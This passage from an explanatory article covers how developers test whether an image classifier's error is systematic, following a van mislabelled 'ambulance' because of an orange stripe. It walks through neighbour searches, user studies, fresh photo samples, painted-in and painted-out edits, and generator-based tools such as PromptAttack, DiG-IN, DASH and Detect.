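The developer investigating the van has an advantage over the engineer with the X-rays, because the developer starts with a misclassified image. If a shortcut caused the error, that image almost certainly contains the signal. The engineer looks at ordinary images, which lack the signal, and has to guess which others to examine.

The training-image rankings suggest that this matters. When Adebayo and colleagues started from an image with a planted signal, the top-ranked training images contained that signal more often for the faulty network than for the clean one, and this held for all three signals, including the blur. The rankings come from estimated influence rather than similar activations, but a neighbour search could work the same way. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also maps which part of an influential training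 image affected the error. In its test case, which resembles the van example, a small patch planted in the training data leads the network to label ships with the same patch "dog".

People may not recognise what the retrieved images share, even when they are the right images, as the participants' ratings show. The ranking consisted of training images, which mostly belong to the predicted class and so look reassuring. A list of test images with their true and predicted labels is more revealing, because seeing a bus and a van both classified as "ambulance" prompts the developer to look for what they have in common. If the shared feature is a visible stripe, the developer has a good chance of finding it without having suspected it. Showing correctly classified vans without stripes alongside these images should make the stripe even easier to find.

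A shared feature is much harder to identify when people can't see it. Suppose faint grain from one camera causes the errors, and that camera happens to stand outside a depot full of striped vans. The neighbours would share both the grain and the stripe, and the developer would almost certainly blame the stripe. Seven errors among the ten neighbours would still be evidence that the mistake repeats, but the explanation would be wrong, and so would any repair based on it.

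The image files may contain a shared feature that a person looking at the images would miss. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner, which hospitals usually record. For the van, the developer can compare the camera, time of day, file format and sharpness of the mislabelled images with those of the correctly labelled ones. If one camera took 20% of the test images but six of the seven mislabelled neighbours, the probability of at least that many by chance would be about 0.0004. That would be strong evidence even after correcting for checking a dozen such properties, although something else about the camera's location could still be causing the errors.

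## Testing the suspected cause on new and altered images

The striped van's neighbours suggest that the orange stripe caused the error, but they can't confirm it, because the search selected them for resembling a misclassified image. To test the stripe, the developer needs pictures of vans chosen without the search, and then pairs of pictures that differ only in the stripe.

### Why neighbours overstate the error rate

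An algorithm that groups similar errors might return only the eight plain delivery vans that the classifier labels "ambulance". A developer could easily conclude that the classifier fails on plain vans, although it mislabels only about 2% of them. Plumb and colleagues describe a similar case with zebra pictures.

The error rate in the group is high because of how the algorithm chose the images, so it is weak evidence about other plain vans. Searching by the classifier's own activations produces the same selection effect to a lesser degree. A clear common theme doesn't rule out this effect, because an algorithm can pick out the misclassified images within any theme.

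### How often people's explanations are right

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* measured how often people draw correct conclusions from such groups. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO's everyday scenes and picked five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 groups.

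Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of images, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 images, wrote a hypothesis about the kind of image on which the network does badly, and marked the images that fitted it. This gave 180 hypotheses, three per group.

The researchers tested the hypotheses with the performance gap:

Gap = (accuracy on D) − (accuracy on Φ),

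where D is the set of all images of the class and Φ is the set of images in D that match the description. If a network finds 80% of all giraffes but only 50% of giraffes behind fences, the gap is 30 percentage points. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 points. To estimate the gap, the researchers ranked the images of the class by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the rest.

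| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, about half of the hypotheses were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Domino, which uses CLIP, did better than PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's own activations, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.06), so the study is weak evidence against searching by activations.

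The number of images a description fitted was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the gap was 0.08. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. This is the most useful result for a developer, because people tend to trust an explanation that covers nearly every image in front of them.

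People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, such as one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. A developer could therefore ask two colleagues to describe the van's neighbours independently, and then test every answer.

The percentages depend on how the researchers found the matching images. CLIP favours clear, typical views, which are easy for the network. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared each matching sample with a similar sample of typical images. When they compared it with the whole class instead, the share of correct Domino hypotheses fell from 73% to 53%. With a third method, which looked for images that matched the description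 better than the class name, the share was 89%. Domino came first and random errors last every time, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

The matching images also seem to have come from the test images that the algorithms had already searched. Some may have been in the groups, which would make the hypotheses look better than they were. The percentages may not apply to the van, because it is a false positive and the errors in this study were missed objects.

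Later user studies add little evidence about whether users' conclusions are correct. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred, without checking whether their conclusions were right. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants corrected a model's errors by strengthening or weakening some of its components. All of them succeeded, but the researchers had planted the errors and made them easy to see, for example by writing misleading text across the picture. One participant fixed the error in four attempts without identifying the problem, so a successful repair doesn't show that someone has understood the cause.

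### Two hundred fresh vans

A developer can check a description by collecting images that match it and counting the errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends using error-finding algorithms to generate hypotheses, then testing them with a separate tool that gathers every image fitting a description, whether or not the model classified it correctly.

For the van, suppose a colleague collects 200 new photographs of delivery vans from the street cameras, choosing them by eye without seeing their activations or predicted labels. Striped vans are rare, so the colleague keeps looking until 30 of the 200 have an orange stripe. The classifier labels 15 of the 30 striped vans "ambulance", and 5 of the 170 plain ones.

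The error rate is 50% for striped vans (95% confidence interval 33% to 67%) and 3% for plain vans (1% to 7%). The intervals are far apart, so the error on striped vans is systematic. The 50% rate is also close to the 45% in the original test set, where the striped vans weren't selected by their activations either.

The classifier is right on 90% of all 200 vans and 50% of the striped ones, so the performance gap is 40 points. (Here "right" means only that it didn't answer "ambulance".) The difference between striped and plain vans is larger, at 47 points, because the average for all 200 vans includes the striped ones, which lower it. If a group made up 90% of its class, its gap could not exceed 10 points, however badly the classifier did on it. For large groups, comparing the group with the rest of the class is therefore more informative.

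The 20 errors among 200 vans don't give the error rate in ordinary use, because the colleague deliberately collected extra striped vans. If 5% of delivery vans on the street have a stripe, the expected rate is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 5%.

Striped vans would then account for almost half of the errors.

Other results would have led to different conclusions:

| Striped vans labelled "ambulance" | Plain vans labelled "ambulance" | What it suggests |
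|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 (33–67%) | 5 of 170 (1–7%) | A systematic error on striped vans |
| 1 of 30 (1–17%) | 5 of 170 (1–7%) | No sign that the stripe matters; the error may be a one-off |
| 6 of 30 (10–37%) | 34 of 170 (15–27%) | A systematic error on delivery vans in general |

A one-off error would produce a result like the second row, but that result would be evidence against only the stripe as the cause. The developer would still have to check other features of the query image, such as the van's angle or the light, before calling the error a one-off. A test on thirty vans also can't rule out a moderate effect from the stripe, since the interval reaches 17%.

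### Looking for counterexamples

The 15 striped vans that the classifier labels correctly are just as important as the 15 it gets wrong, because calculating an error rate requires both. They are easy to overlook because most tools respond to a hypothesis by retrieving more images like the ones that suggested it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* proposes that tools instead look for images that contradict the user's hypothesis, to counter the tendency to notice only what confirms it. Several participants in its study asked for other images to check their descriptions against.

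Counterexamples can also improve the description. Suppose the classifier mislabels 14 of the 16 vans whose stripe runs the full length of the side (88%), but only one of the 14 vans with a shorter stripe (7%). "Delivery van with a full-length orange stripe" is then a much better description. But the developer found this pattern by comparing the same 30 vans, and enough comparisons would turn up some pattern by luck, so the new description needs to be tested on another batch of photographs.

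If the classifier treats the stripe as evidence, it should also miss real ambulances without a stripe more often than striped ones. *LADDER* (2024) tests hypotheses this way. A language model proposes attributes that a classifier may rely on, and the program checks whether the error rate is higher on images of the class that lack each attribute. If the classifier recognises unstriped ambulances well, it has other evidence for the class, and the stripe may be sufficient but not necessary for the label.

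### Painting the stripe in and out

Even the fresh photographs can't prove that the stripe causes the errors. Most of the striped vans might belong to one courier company, which also uses a taller model with a roof rack. The errors could then come from the model of van instead of the stripe. To tell which is responsible, the developer has to change only the stripe.

In the simplest test, the developer paints out the stripe in the photographs of all 30 striped vans and runs them through the classifier again. Suppose 13 of the 15 mislabelled vans change to "delivery van" and none of the correct ones change to "ambulance". If the edit had no real effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 13 changes going from "ambulance" to "delivery van" would be 1 in 8,192.

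It matters that the developer edits all 30 vans, because many errors lie close to the border between two classes, and almost any change to the image will correct some of them. Someone who edited only the 15 errors could mistake these corrections for an effect of the stripe. A control edit also helps. If repainting an equally large area without a stripe changes only one label, repainting alone does not explain the changed labels in the main test.

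The reverse edit comes closer to the original question, because it creates new false positives. Suppose the developer adds an orange stripe to the 165 plain vans that the classifier got right, and it now labels 58 of them "ambulance". A green stripe of the same size changes the label of only 4. The orange stripe alone is enough to cause the error on about 35% of these vans. The error rate for real striped vans is higher, at 50%, so something else they share, such as the roof rack, may contribute.

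Automatic editors can do this on a larger scale. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that lets the user switch a named concept on or off and changes only the relevant parts of the image. On photographs of celebrities, it changed the classifier's answer at least as often as earlier methods and kept the pictures closer to the originals. The editor also preserves correlations between features, which makes the results look more natural. This could be a disadvantage when testing a single cause, because a second feature may change along with the first. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from other methods, where changing a person's hair colour also changed their apparent gender. An editor trained on street scenes might likewise add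 a blue light whenever it added a stripe.

### Generating vans from descriptions

Sometimes there are too few photographs to edit. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that a search for error groups can't reveal failures that barely appear in the test data. A developer can use an image generator to make the missing pictures, such as vans with and without a stripe, in any weather and from any side.

PromptAttack, the method that found the orange minivans labelled "snowplow", does this systematically. Metzen and colleagues tested 1,230 of the 18,720 descriptions that their five attributes allow. They chose these so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. They generated 16 pictures for each description and recorded the median probability that a classifier gave to the wrong class. The median is a sensible choice because a few failed pictures hardly affect it.

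The researchers first tested PromptAttack on errors they had planted themselves. They built a classifier that tells cars from trucks and made it fail on a particular combination of colour, background and type of car. They repeated the test for 20 of the 100 possible combinations. PromptAttack ranked the planted combination near the top, and using more than about 16 pictures per description brought little improvement. The choice of generator mattered much more. An older version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, did far better than two newer ones, which let the car's colour spill into the background or coloured only part of the car.

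That kind of mistake would be serious for the van, because a generator given the description "a white delivery van with an orange stripe" might produce an orange van, or a white van in front of an orange wall. The developer therefore has to check the pictures as well as the descriptions. When Metzen and colleagues checked theirs, they found that many of the "rear view" minivans were seen partly from the side, and that the generator had mostly produced good lighting for "lightning". One of the classifier errors they reported, a minivan labelled "police van", had "lightning" in its description.

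Generated pictures can also make a classifier look better than it is. ConvNeXt-B hardly ever mistook the generated orange minivans for snowploughs, but it did so with more than a third of the 16 real ones, so a developer who tested it only on generated pictures would have missed this error. Sixteen photographs are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is too large to ignore.

### Steering a generator with the classifier

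PromptAttack can only find errors that someone can put into words. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses the classifier to steer the image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, guided by a text that it first converts into numbers. DiG-IN repeatedly adjusts the noise and these numbers to bring the finished picture closer to a chosen goal.

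One goal is to make two classifiers disagree as much as possible about a class y. DiG-IN then looks for a picture x that maximises

p₁(y | x) − p₂(y | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to y. The researchers compared a classifier based on CLIP, which chooses the class name that best matches the picture, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. CLIP gave the label "steel arch bridge" to stone bridges, "waffle iron" to waffles, and "wooden spoon" to a spoon on a wooden table.

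They looked for real photographs that confirmed these errors and found many for the bridges and spoons. The results for the waffles were less clear, because some of those photographs misled the ConvNeXt too. CLIP also labels 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge", which is independent evidence that the generated bridge picture had led to a real systematic error.

DiG-IN can also start from a misclassified photograph and change it just enough to correct the label. The goal is then to maximise

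log p(y | x) − d(x, x₀),

where y is the correct class, x₀ is the original photograph and d measures how much the background has changed. When the researchers did this for mislabelled viaducts, the shape of the arch changed, which suggests that CLIP uses the arch to tell the two kinds of bridge apart.

The test most relevant to the van changes a suspected feature while keeping the object. The researchers altered photographs to make one unit of the network more or less active while keeping the animal nearly the same. Increasing one unit's activity added sand around a fiddler crab, and decreasing it removed the sand. Changing the activity of a unit for "prairie chicken" added or removed dry grass in the same way. In both cases, the network's confidence in the class changed dramatically.

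*Spurious Features Everywhere* then produced false positives from photographs of other classes. It altered photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen one of the neural PCA directions it had marked as spurious for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the network classified both images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared. This is strong evidence that the water alone can trigger the label.

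To apply this to the van, the developer would have to mark the stripe's area by hand and protect the rest of the picture. DiG-IN protects either the object or its background from change, and the stripe is part of the van. If the developer protected the whole van, the generator could hardly alter the stripe, but leaving the van unprotected could let its shape and windows change as well.

### From a generated error to real ones

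A steered generator keeps going until it produces an error, so a successful picture proves only that the error is possible. The selection effect is even stronger here than in a list of neighbours. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, the same team's later work, use generated pictures only as a starting point for a search among real ones. They study models that answer questions about images and look for false positives, where the model answers yes to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" although there is no leopard. For each object, the method works as follows:

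1. Write 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model, and generate a picture from each.
2. Adjust each picture until the model says yes while a separate object detector finds no such object.
3. Retrieve the 20 most similar real images for each picture from a collection of billions, and keep those with the same error.
4. For each real error, retrieve 50 more similar images and check whether the error repeats, leaving out near-copies.
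5. Merge overlapping groups.

The team used two versions of this method, one of which searched with the written descriptions instead of pictures, and found more than 19,000 groups containing 950,000 images across three models and 380 objects. Some of the errors were predictable, such as music sheets taken for a cello, but others were not, such as beads taken for a leopard.

The fourth step checks whether the error repeats on similar images or was isolated, which is almost exactly the question about the van. But the finished groups contain only the images that the model got wrong. To get an error rate, a developer would also need to count how many of the 50 similar images the model got right. Because no person checks the images, some apparent errors may be objects that the detector missed.

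### Changing one feature at a time

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, January 2026) presents Detect, which doesn't need a suspected cause to start with. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose pictures depend on thousands of adjustable numbers called channels. Many channels control something recognisable, such as the lighting or the height of a person's eyebrows.

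Detect generates a picture, estimates which channels affect the classifier's score most, and changes these one at a time by a fixed amount. If the score for the class drops by more than 40%, the channel counts as influential. A vision-language model then compares the pictures before and after and judges whether the change concerns the object. If it doesn't, the influential channel counts as spurious.

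The researchers tested two networks, ResNet50 and SWAG ViT, that detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, at 99.7% for ResNet50 and 99.2% for SWAG ViT. But 65% of ResNet50's influential channels concerned glasses, compared with 41% of SWAG ViT's. Some of ResNet50's spurious channels concerned eyebrow height and clothing, while some of SWAG ViT's concerned face width and lighting.

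These percentages may be unreliable, because the reported counts of relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the stated number of channels for both networks. There may be double counting or a mistake. The figures for influential pictures do add up, and counting those instead gives shares of 79% and 33%, an even greater contrast. A drop in the score also doesn't have to change the label, so the result shows that SWAG ViT is sensitive to lighting, but not that it often makes errors because of it.

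The channels aren't perfectly separate either. The researchers cite a score of 0.75 for the channels they use, on a scale where 1 means each channel controls exactly one thing. If a change clearly affected the glasses and slightly affected something else, they ignored the smaller effect.

For the van, Detect would need a StyleGAN trained on street vehicles, with a channel that controls the stripe. If only one van in twenty has a stripe, the generator may never learn such a channel, and Detect would give no information about stripes. Detect is better suited to common properties such as colour, brightness or viewing angle, which a developer might not have thought of testing.

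### When the altered images are to blame

Edited and generated images may be unnatural and cause errors of their own in any of these tests. For example, a badly painted stripe could leave blurred edges that no street camera would record. If those edges caused the classifier's mistake, the test would not show that it has trouble with striped vans.

The altered image may also no longer show what it is supposed to. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that automatic checks accepted 84% of generated test images as valid, meaning recognisable as something the classifier should handle. Even valid images didn't always keep their intended label. For example, a handwritten 9 might have turned into a 4, so a classifier that answered "4" would be right.

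Better generators reduce the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator on five tasks, with 364 people judging the results. On complex photographs, diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their label. For handwritten digits, simpler generators were good enough.

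However, these programs keep changing a picture until the classifier gets it wrong. An easy way to do that is to alter a picture of a van until it no longer shows one, so the search favours pictures that a developer should discard. Generators also don't recognise some names. When Augustin and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, it drew a person.

The objection is more serious for error rates than for comparisons. If the developer generates 100 striped vans and the classifier mislabels 40, some of those errors may come from the generator. If it mislabels only 3 of 100 plain vans from the same generator, the general unnaturalness of generated images can't explain the difference, though a flaw that appears only with the stripe still could. The green stripe is a good control because it requires the same editing. Another control is to run a photograph through the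 generator without asking for any change. If the classifier's label changes anyway, the generator caused the change.

People should also check the pictures without knowing what the classifier answered, and discard those that don't show a delivery van. A second classifier can help, as ConvNeXt-B did with the minivans. If it labels the same pictures correctly, they probably show delivery vans. If it also fails, the pictures may be bad, or both classifiers may have learned the same shortcut.

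### When photographs and edits disagree

New photographs test whether the classifier fails on a group of images, while edits test whether a particular feature causes the failure, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Suppose the classifier mislabels half of the real striped vans, but painting out the stripes changes almost nothing. The error is still systematic, since it affects a group that people can describe, but the stripes aren't the cause. The cause might be the height of the courier company's vans, which the developer could check by photographing the same model without stripes. Adding striped vans of ordinary height to the training set would probably not help much.

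A painted stripe might instead raise the "ambulance" score of nearly every van without changing many labels, and new photographs of striped vans might produce no more errors than those of plain vans. The classifier would then have learned to use the stripe, but other evidence would usually outweigh it. The original error would still need another explanation, perhaps a stripe combined with a reflection that looked like a blue light. A developer could test that by adding both to the same photographs, since a combination can cause errors that neither feature causes alone.
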